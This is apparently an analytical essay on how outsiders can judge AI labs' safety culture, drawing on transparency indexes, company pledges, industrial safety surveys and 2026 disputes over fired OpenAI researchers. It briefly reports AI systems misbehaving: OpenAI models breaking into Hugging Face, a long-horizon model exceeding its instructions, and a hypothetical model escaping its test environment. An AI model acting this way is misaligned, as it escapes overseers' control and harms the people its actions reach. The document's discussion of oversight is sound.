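### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and labour used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure.

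Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and they raised their scores by almost 10 points on average by clarifying or adding to their disclosures.

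The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. One explanation Wan and colleagues suggest is that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they ask harder questions. If that is right, the scores partly reflect how demanding a company's customers are.

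Companies were also more likely to report their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Just three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The researchers note that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting capabilities helps it sell.

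About a fifth of the questions concern how a company handles risk, including who reviews a model before release, how it deals with misuse and whether it protects whistleblowers. Even on these questions, a company earns the point by disclosing its practice, so a weak whistleblower policy that is published can earn a point that an excellent unpublished one does not. On some questions, a company can also score by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. These rules are sensible for measuring transparency, but they make the total a poor measure of safety culture.

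The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. But they replaced or changed 91 of the 100 questions and deliberately made several stricter, so the average could have fallen even if every company had published exactly what it did the year before. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

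Anthropic scored highest in both ratings among the companies they share, and Mistral and xAI were in the bottom three of both. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be, because both groups of raters read many of the same documents.

### Checking promises against actions

A published commitment gives outsiders something to compare with what a company later does. In 2025 Wang and colleagues examined the promises that 16 AI companies had made to the Biden administration. According to a summary by Wan and colleagues, the promise to protect models from theft had the least public evidence, since 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. When Wan and colleagues later asked a partly different group of 13 companies, eight disclosed their security measures, and some of those disclosures were new. Some of the silent companies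 may therefore have been keeping their promise. Such a study tests whether companies have shown that they kept a promise, which is easier to establish than whether they kept it.

Public records can give outsiders a firmer way to check what a company says about itself. In 2023 xAI became a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It quietly dropped that status in May 2024, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. Its lawyers may have reused an old description, but anyone who looked up the company's charter could have found the error without xAI's help.

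Outsiders can also check some claims by testing the product. The programmer Simon Willison found that the system prompts Anthropic published for its chatbot left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use. The omission may be harmless, but anyone who assumed the published prompts were complete would have been wrong about what text the model was given.

The most important change in recent commitments is about pausing. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies may have given up the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. They may also have concluded that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Outsiders can't tell which from the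 new text. It would help to know whether any model was near a threshold when the company rewrote the pledge, and whether anyone inside objected.

Anthropic and Meta weakened their commitments on pausing, but their grades for safety frameworks rose. Anthropic's went from a C+ in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in July 2026, and Meta's went from a D+ to a C-. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grades may reflect the fuller detail in the new frameworks, and the panel had also gained a member. A reader who saw only the grades would have concluded that the companies' commitments had become stronger.

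The institute drew a broader conclusion in the title of its announcement of the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The grades support this only loosely, because reviewers graded whole domains rather than individual promises. A better test would list each promise with its date and record whether the company kept it, broke it, rewrote it before it applied, or left no evidence either way. Promises rewritten shortly before they would have applied deserve their own category, since an outsider who counted only broken promises would miss them.

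### Missing answers, admissions and costly decisions

Some outputs are more informative than others because a company had an obvious reason to avoid them.

xAI did not complete the institute's 2026 survey, although it had answered earlier ones. Outsiders knew it was able to answer, so they can infer more from its silence than from Mistral's. It may have stopped answering because its answers had got worse. However, the rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI in February, two months before the survey went out, and the people who used to fill it in may have left or been busy. Anthropic sent a report to the Transparency Index in 2024 but not in 2025, and still scored fourth. One unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence, but it would be stronger if the company also stopped publishing test results or let its documents go out of date.

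The lack of a safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also has two plausible explanations. The companies may have no settled plan for dangerous capabilities. Or the lack may reflect the Chinese system, in which, as the institute explained to its reviewers, binding rules and government filings matter more than voluntary pledges. The second explanation does not apply to Mistral, but the company signed the EU Code in full and may have given the regulator documents that the public cannot see.

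Unflattering admissions are harder to explain away, because a careless company has little reason to make them. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to say how its outside tests related to internal use, and the institute recommended that it assess the risks before internal use begins. The recommendation is reasonable, but the other companies avoided the same criticism by not answering. If raters want more admissions, they should mark a blank answer at least as harshly as a bad one.

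OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that pre-release tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. The failures appeared while staff were using the model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited use. A sympathetic reader would credit the company for noticing a problem, stopping and telling the public. A critic would reply that staff were already using the model when OpenAI discovered what its tests could not catch, which fits the company's survey answer about testing after internal use had begun. The episode is evidence of both how the company responds to a failure and how much risk it accepts beforehand.

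The most persuasive outputs are decisions that hurt the company's business, but the reason for the decision matters as much as the size of the loss. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also hold back a model that did. OpenAI's pause may have had a commercial motive, and it interrupted only limited internal use, so the company may have lost little. A delay over a danger that customers would never notice, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, would be better evidence.

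Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department had a clearer financial cost. The company lost the contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, although the refusal may also have earned it goodwill among customers and staff. An interviewer later asked chief executive Dario Amodei whether the model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep to a stated limit, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether customers respect its limits.

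### The case for public documents

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. That is a good argument for inside access, but public documents have advantages that access cannot provide.

Anyone can check claims about published documents. If a reviewer claims that a framework lets executives overrule the safety team, a sceptic can read the passage and disagree, which makes mistakes easier to find, including mistakes by the raters. When an evaluator visits a company and reports that staff seemed comfortable raising concerns, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, because usually nobody can repeat the visit.

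Documents also let outsiders compare companies and years. The Future of Life Institute could assess nine companies in one edition of its ratings, including several that have shown little interest in outside scrutiny. Evaluators who need inside access can study only the companies that grant it, which may be the more careful ones. Comparing years works only if raters keep their questions stable. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so its trends are easier to interpret than those of the Transparency Index, even though its grades depend more on judgement.

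Publishing also creates a record that others can check a company against. Reviewers could see that companies had retreated from their pledges on pausing because the older pledges were still available. If the companies had made those pledges privately to a visiting evaluator, they could have dropped them without anyone outside noticing. Published claims also give reviewers with inside access something definite to test, as when METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

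People can read a company's public documents without its goodwill. Evaluators who want to return next year have a reason to soften a harsh finding, because the company can refuse to invite them again. The institute had little access to lose when it gave xAI an F, since it did not have the company's survey answers and could still read its charter, framework and published prompts.

For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI tracked what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. The group makes a related case against relying on private channels, warning that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information through them. A regulator may learn more from a confidential filing than from a public one, but customers, journalists and job applicants cannot read it or tell whether the regulator acted on it.

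Ratings can also change what companies publish. In 2024 the companies in the Transparency Index released new information on an average of about 17 of its 100 questions, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. This made the companies more transparent, but it would improve their safety culture only if gathering the answers led someone inside to notice and fix a problem, which outsiders cannot tell from the published reports.

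## Staff surveys and what later investigations found

Employees often know things about a company's safety work that its published documents leave out, and a questionnaire is the cheapest way to ask them. The Future of Life Institute listed no anonymised staff survey about raising concerns for any AI company it rated, so most of the evidence comes from older industries. Researchers in those industries can compare survey answers with a plant's safety record or with the findings of an inquiry into a later accident.

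### How a questionnaire becomes a score

A safety climate questionnaire usually asks staff how much they agree with a list of statements. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed one that covered 97% of US nuclear power plants. Its developers took 110 statements from industry principles, international guidance, inspectors' experience and earlier surveys. One was "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Staff answered on a seven-point scale or could say they did not know.

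In the summer of 2010 the survey team emailed about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and asked senior managers to encourage them to take part. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded. After discarding incomplete answers, the team had 2,876 respondents at 63 sites, or about 46 per site.

They then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Using a random half of the respondents, they found nine groups, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and a questioning attitude. They dropped 50 statements that many people could not answer or that overlapped with others, and used the other half to check that the nine groups still fitted. A site's score was the average of its respondents' answers.

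An average like this describes a plant only if colleagues answer somewhat alike. Judging from the published figures, differences between plants accounted for about 6% of the variation in individual answers, and the rest was between people at the same plant. With 46 respondents per plant, individual differences largely cancel out, so about 73% of the variation in plant averages reflects real differences between plants. With ten respondents per plant, that share would fall below 40%. Surveying ten people at each of several AI labs would therefore be a poor way to rank the labs.

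The method also depends on honest answers, and people may answer some statements in ways that flatter themselves. Nearly everyone strongly agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, and that group of statements averaged 6.5 out of 7. These answers had little connection with how well the plant performed. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people judge their own attitudes more favourably than those of their co-workers or their organisation. AI engineers would probably give equally uninformative answers if a survey asked whether they personally cared about safety.

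People who distrust a survey may not answer it, and about half of those invited did not respond. The nuclear questionnaire also asked for each person's plant, work group and employment status. Those details identify nobody in a large maintenance department, but they might identify the only contractor on a lab's five-person safety team.

### How well scores track performance

Morrow and colleagues compared each site's score with 11 measures of performance in the year of the survey and the year after. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means sites with higher scores had fewer problems. The table gives the results for six of the measures.

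| Problem at the plant | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | Not significant | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | Not significant |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Accidents that injured staff | Not significant | Not significant |

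The overall score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but with only three in both years. The researchers also tested each of the nine groups of statements separately, which made 220 correlations in all. About 11 of those would look significant by chance even if the survey measured nothing relevant. Far more were significant, and almost all ran in the expected direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could account for some of the individual results.

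A correlation of −0.37 is useful but weak evidence about any one plant. If scores and shutdowns both followed bell curves, a plant in the better half on the survey would have about a 62% chance of being in the better half on shutdowns, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This is only a rough estimate of how much a good score should change an outsider's belief, because many plants had no unplanned shutdowns.

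Studies in other industries have found links of similar size. In 2009 Christian and colleagues pooled earlier research and found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its safety outcomes. That figure rests on six studies and is stronger than in the raw data because it was corrected for measurement error. Another review, of 11 studies, found a correlation of −0.24 with injury rates. Correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported both the climate and their own behaviour, so a wish to make a good impression could have inflated the link.

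It is also hard to tell whether low survey scores precede a poor safety record or result from it. A run of emergency shutdowns, for example, could lower staff's confidence in management and so lower the score. In a 2006 review, Clarke found a correlation between safety climate and accidents of 0.22 in studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 in studies that followed workers forward. If the correlation existed only because accidents lowered scores, the first figure should have been larger. But only six studies followed workers forward, and a five-year study by Neal and Griffin found that safety climate did not predict the next year's accident rate.

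Injury rates are a questionable test of a safety survey. *Risk weighted safety culture profiling* criticises researchers who call a questionnaire valid because its results correlate slightly with accident rates, which are themselves a doubtful measure of safety. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that large accidents can have many causes largely unrelated to the hazards that workplace safety programmes target. Handrails that prevent falls, for example, do not prevent explosions. Likewise, the number of minor misuse incidents at an AI lab may be a poor guide to how the lab would handle a model that tried to escape its test environment.

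Major accidents are too rare for correlations of this kind, so researchers have instead looked for organisations that happened to survey their staff shortly before one.

### Snorre A

Snorre A is an oil and gas platform off Norway, which Statoil (now Equinor) operated in 2004. Researchers surveyed its safety culture in 2003. In November 2004 the crew was preparing to reuse part of an existing well, which was cheaper than drilling a new one, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. When the crew pulled out a length of pipe, it acted like a piston and sucked gas into the well. The gas then escaped through a worn section of casing and up from the seabed, according to Statoil (2005).

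A cloud of gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Most of the staff left by helicopter, and about 35 stayed to regain control of the well. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) report that those who stayed broke several safety rules to restore the main power, then pumped drilling mud into the well until the flow stopped.

Statoil's first inquiry blamed poor planning, a poor grasp of the risk and a failure to follow the company's own governing documents, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. A fuller analysis, which the company summarised in *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found weaknesses in organisation, management and work processes, and concluded that critical questions had not been welcome enough.

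*Assessing safety culture*, by the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen, compares the 2003 survey, which used a five-point scale of agreement, with two investigations of the blowout. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) summarises the result as an inverse relationship: the investigators found weaknesses where the survey had suggested strengths.

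The crew may have answered the survey honestly. People who routinely adjust a procedure to keep a job on schedule may stop thinking of it as breaking a rule. They can then sincerely agree that "we follow procedures" even when an investigator who checks the documents finds repeated departures. Wackers and Coeckelbergh argue that safety-critical work on Snorre A had become part of a culture of optimising business performance. If optimising performance had become an underlying assumption, in Schein's sense, a questionnaire would probably not have revealed it.

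The investigators could also have been wrong, because knowing that the well had blown out makes earlier choices look more reckless than they seemed at the time. *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) warns that blaming "culture" can end the search for causes too early. More than a year passed between the survey and the blowout, so conditions on the platform may also have changed.

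Later events support the investigators to some extent. After another Statoil well incident, on the rig Songa Endurance, the regulator found failings that largely matched those behind the Snorre A incident and a 2010 incident on the Gullfaks C platform. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* concluded that years of improvement work had had too little effect in parts of the company. Hindsight alone is unlikely to explain why the same weaknesses were found over more than a decade, although the same regulator may have looked for the same things each time.

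Even so, one good score before one accident isn't enough to conclude that surveys are useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 platforms score well and have a 1% chance of a serious accident, while the other 200 score badly and have a 3% chance. The survey is informative, because low scorers are three times as likely to have an accident. But on average the high scorers would have eight accidents and the low scorers six, so most accidents would follow a good score. To judge the survey, researchers would also need to investigate platforms that had no accident.

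### A survey weeks before a helicopter accident

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a case with a much shorter gap between survey and accident. In September 2013 they surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Dutch air force, and in October one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Each of the survey's 28 questions gave five descriptions of working life in random order, and staff picked the one closest to their own squadron instead of marking a scale of agreement. Thirty-one of the 76 staff answered.

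Their answers described a confident and open squadron. Eighty-seven per cent chose the description in which all employees may judge safety for themselves and act on their judgment. Half said sharing mistakes was standard practice, and 73 per cent said watching each other for stress or fatigue was part of the job.

The accident inquiry described a crew that behaved less openly. The crew sensibly refused a parking spot they thought was too small. The marshaller guiding them left in annoyance, and they carried on without one. The co-pilot saw the light post but didn't mention it because he or she thought it was far enough away. The crew was irritated and distracted, and did nothing to compensate.

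Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey predicted the opposite of what happened, since traits rated as strengths in the survey, such as employees' freedom to decide, contributed to the accident. One accident involving one crew is too little evidence for that conclusion. The researchers themselves matched the inquiry's findings to the survey's categories after the accident, and some matches are strained. For instance, they treated the inquiry's remark that employees should know the relevant rules as a sign of a middling safety culture.

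Although the survey's overall results were reassuring, the most common answer to one question, from 39% of respondents, was that nothing changes after someone writes a safety report. The inquiry noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. A commander who read the survey question by question would have had reason to ask what the squadron had learned from that collision.

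### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Five weeks earlier its owner, Transocean, had brought in two inspectors from the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register. The inspectors ran focus groups and private interviews with at least 40 workers over five days, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites a New York Times report. Energy Voice reports that the review also covered three other rigs and the Houston headquarters, and that it followed "a series of serious accidents and near hits".

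Workers told the inspectors that they often saw unsafe behaviour and feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010). Some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance. In a passage quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, one worker complained that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock. Nearly 40% of those interviewed across the four rigs believed that the company investigated problems only to assign blame.

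The same review also found that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, according to a passage quoted in *Fear Kills*, by the consultancy Eblin Group. This does not necessarily contradict the fear of reprisals, because pointing out a loose handrail is easier than admitting to having dropped a tool down the well. A questionnaire that asked only about "raising concerns" could have missed the fear of reporting one's own mistakes.

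Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* reported that Transocean's summary rated safety management on the rig as "relatively strong" and that the company said workers thought well of the rig's managers. A Transocean spokesperson also pointed to seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work, according to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*. An outsider who saw only the summary and the injury record would have had little reason to worry.

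The later investigation found problems that the workers had only partly described. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists changes to the plan for temporarily closing the well that BP, which had leased the rig, and Transocean made without first assessing the hazards. It also faults Transocean's bonus scheme for giving too little weight to preventing major accidents. The interviews had given good grounds for concern about the rig, but they could not have shown which step would go wrong, and they left only 35 days to act before the explosion.

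### Texas City and Boeing

Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Chemical Safety Board investigators noticed an "eerie resemblance" between Deepwater Horizon and an earlier explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The Texas City explosion killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 in March 2005. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their good safety record.

Staff had given a very different picture months earlier. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study the site's safety culture. According to the board's 2007 report on the explosion, the consultants surveyed more than a thousand people and interviewed over a hundred. They found that the workforce had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe, and that many staff believed managers rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. Injury rates had meanwhile been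 improving, but a count of ordinary injuries could not reflect the fear of explosions among the people who worked with the equipment.

The consultants delivered their findings about two months before the explosion. Managers at the site therefore had an accurate warning, but it did not lead to changes in time. The study was internal, and outsiders learned of it only through the investigation.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. A panel of outside experts read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people. In February 2024, it concluded that this evidence did not show the commitment to safety that Boeing described. Senior managers and other staff saw the safety culture differently, and some employees doubted that the reporting system would protect them from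 retaliation.

Although the panel's members knew about the crashes, hindsight affected them less than it affected the investigators of Snorre A, because the panel had not set out to explain one particular accident. The panel could also compare managers' accounts with those of the engineers below them. A company-wide average or interviews with executives alone would have concealed the difference between the two.

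### Why some surveys gave a warning

The clearest warnings came from studies that included interviews. The Lloyd's Register inspectors and the Telos consultants both talked to workers, while the Snorre A survey relied on workers' ratings of how much they agreed with statements. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2017) found that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's national rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. In an interview, a worker can bring up a danger the survey's designers didn't think of. This matters especially in AI, where the designers may not know which risks to ask about.

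However, interviews may not be the whole explanation. Transocean called in Lloyd's Register because it had had serious accidents, and a manager who hires consultants to study safety culture may already suspect a problem. Studies of troubled organisations tend to find trouble whatever method they use. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the reasons for using it. When a lab suddenly commissions a culture review, outsiders can still learn something by asking what prompted it.

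Survey answers may also depend on who asks the questions. Norway's petroleum regulator surveyed 231 offshore managers, technical staff and worker representatives in 2010, and some admitted that operations had started without measures to reduce the risk, according to News in English's *Survey reveals offshore risk*. Admitting that to the regulator could have brought trouble, so the answers are more believable than praise would have been. Staff can also be frank about their own employer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) says that numerous surveys at the US nuclear regulator found a fear of reprisal among staff. The group campaigns on nuclear safety and may have stressed the worst results, but employees were evidently willing to report this fear in surveys.

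A warning is useful only if someone with authority acts on it. Norway's rail administration worked hard to improve after the 2010 assessment, but when Rolfsen followed up in 2011, the improvement work had many of the organisational weaknesses it was meant to correct. A lab that publishes a poor survey result with a list of planned reforms has admitted something unflattering, but the list shows only that managers have read the result, not that the reforms will work.

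Outsiders could learn from similar surveys at AI labs if the labs published enough detail. METR has already criticised one staff survey at Anthropic. A figure such as "85% of staff agree" means little by itself, because most people agree with positive statements about their workplace. The average score at US nuclear plants was 5.6 out of 7, and Morrow and colleagues note that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Readers would need the exact questions, the response rate, results for large enough teams, and the main themes of the written comments. An outside body should also write the summary, because Transocean's summary gave readers a much better impression than the workers' comments did.

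A survey's results also depend on its questions. The crew of Deepwater Horizon might have come close to meeting the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark, since almost everyone felt able to raise concerns. A lab should therefore also ask staff whether they would report their own mistakes, and whether anything changed the last time someone did.

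## What employees and former employees say in public

Some employees publicly describe how a lab does its safety work, in resignation posts, open letters and interviews. The company neither commissions nor clears these accounts, so they can include things that would never appear in a system card. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. If this is accurate, it shows outsiders how executives responded when safety conflicted with a deadline, which is hard to learn from OpenAI's own publications.

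### Who speaks and what they can see

Outsiders hear from only a few of a lab's staff, who are not typical. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees. At the careful lab, 50 have serious safety concerns and one in ten of them speaks publicly. At the careless lab, 200 have such concerns, but they are more afraid to speak publicly and only one in 40 does. Each lab then has five public critics. The number of critics is therefore a poor measure of safety culture, and what they say matters more.

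People who leave may be more worried than those who stay, and their knowledge goes out of date. Some resent the company, and others move to jobs where criticizing it helps them. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said it had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). He later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he now has a professional interest in outside scrutiny of labs. That is a reason to check his account but not to dismiss it, since what he saw at OpenAI may have led him to this work.

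Current employees have reasons to speak well of their lab or say nothing. Many own shares that could lose value in a scandal, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can reveal. They may also like their colleagues and believe they can do more good by staying.

Even a frank employee sees only part of a company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction that drew more than 100 million views. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. That work put him in a good position to judge how fast models are improving, but perhaps not how managers respond to a failed safety test. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to his decision, so he left Anthropic partly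 in response to events at OpenAI.

### The 2024 disputes and what changed

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was content or had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

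The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, create anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing the company of recklessness but giving few details. The lack of detail makes the letter weaker evidence, although the signatories may have been unable to say more without breaking the agreements they were complaining about.

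Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some of its own agreements, but said it would not enforce them against former staff who raised safety concerns.

California's SB 53 made some of the letter's requests law in January 2026. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

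California protects reports made to the government or inside the company, but not disclosures to the press or private groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act, goes further than California by protecting people who go public under certain conditions, for instance if a regulator has failed to act.

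### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

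OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not say publicly which rules they broke or what information was involved.

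According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If OpenAI feared spying, it had good reason to enforce its secrecy rules, but it may also have been too quick to suspect a leak.

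The three researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and each added a few details on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without giving details, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

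OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of a September news article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which they say undermined their work. They are mainly concerned about a chilling effect on staff, who are "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end in sudden dismissal. They ask OpenAI to host outside evaluators as it promised, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In an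 internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What an outsider can infer from each account

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI accuses the researchers of breaking policies, while the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time and that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation. People can follow normal practice and still break a written rule, as the crew of Snorre A seems to have done. If OpenAI had a rule against disappearing messages, it would apply even to chats that contained no secrets, so the researchers could have broken a policy without leaking anything.

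If the three knowingly and repeatedly shared secrets, their dismissal is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent. A careful lab would also dismiss people for that, because stolen model designs could help someone build a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. If the stated reasons were a pretext, OpenAI punished staff for talking to evaluators it had invited. That would be strong evidence of a weak safety culture, and later inside assessments would be less informative because staff would have learned to be careful around evaluators.

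It's also possible that the three broke rules many of their colleagues ignored too. The important question would then be why OpenAI singled them out. It might have wanted to get rid of critics, or might have tightened security after the bugging arrest and started with the cases it happened to find.

The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever account is true, because most employees know only what the company and the three researchers have told them. But the researchers' claim about a chilling effect is second-hand, since they no longer work there. An anonymous staff questionnaire would test the claim better, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

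Outsiders cannot tell from public information which account is right. They would need the text of the policies, the findings of the investigation, and evidence of how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. Some of the messages may no longer exist. METR could say whether Korbak's communications were unusual, but it declined to comment, perhaps because it hopes to work with OpenAI again. OpenAI's silence about the details is also weak evidence, since employers rarely publish personnel files. The House Democrats asked the company to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

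An earlier dispute makes it more plausible that OpenAI's rules were unclear. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, which the blogger thezvi relayed in *OpenAI #8*, the company had objected to a safety document he had shared with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, which he considered normal practice. Balesni's defence two years later was very similar. OpenAI may have been enforcing a reasonable rule both times, but if so, it had time between the disputes to make sure its safety staff understood the rule.

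The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to shut evaluators out. In November, however, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would send embedded assessors, though with restrictions on their contact with staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Favourable accounts

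The largest show of staff support for an AI company's leadership came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. About 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety culture, because employees had other reasons to sign. The crisis had put a planned sale of their shares at risk, and refusing would have been awkward once most colleagues had signed.

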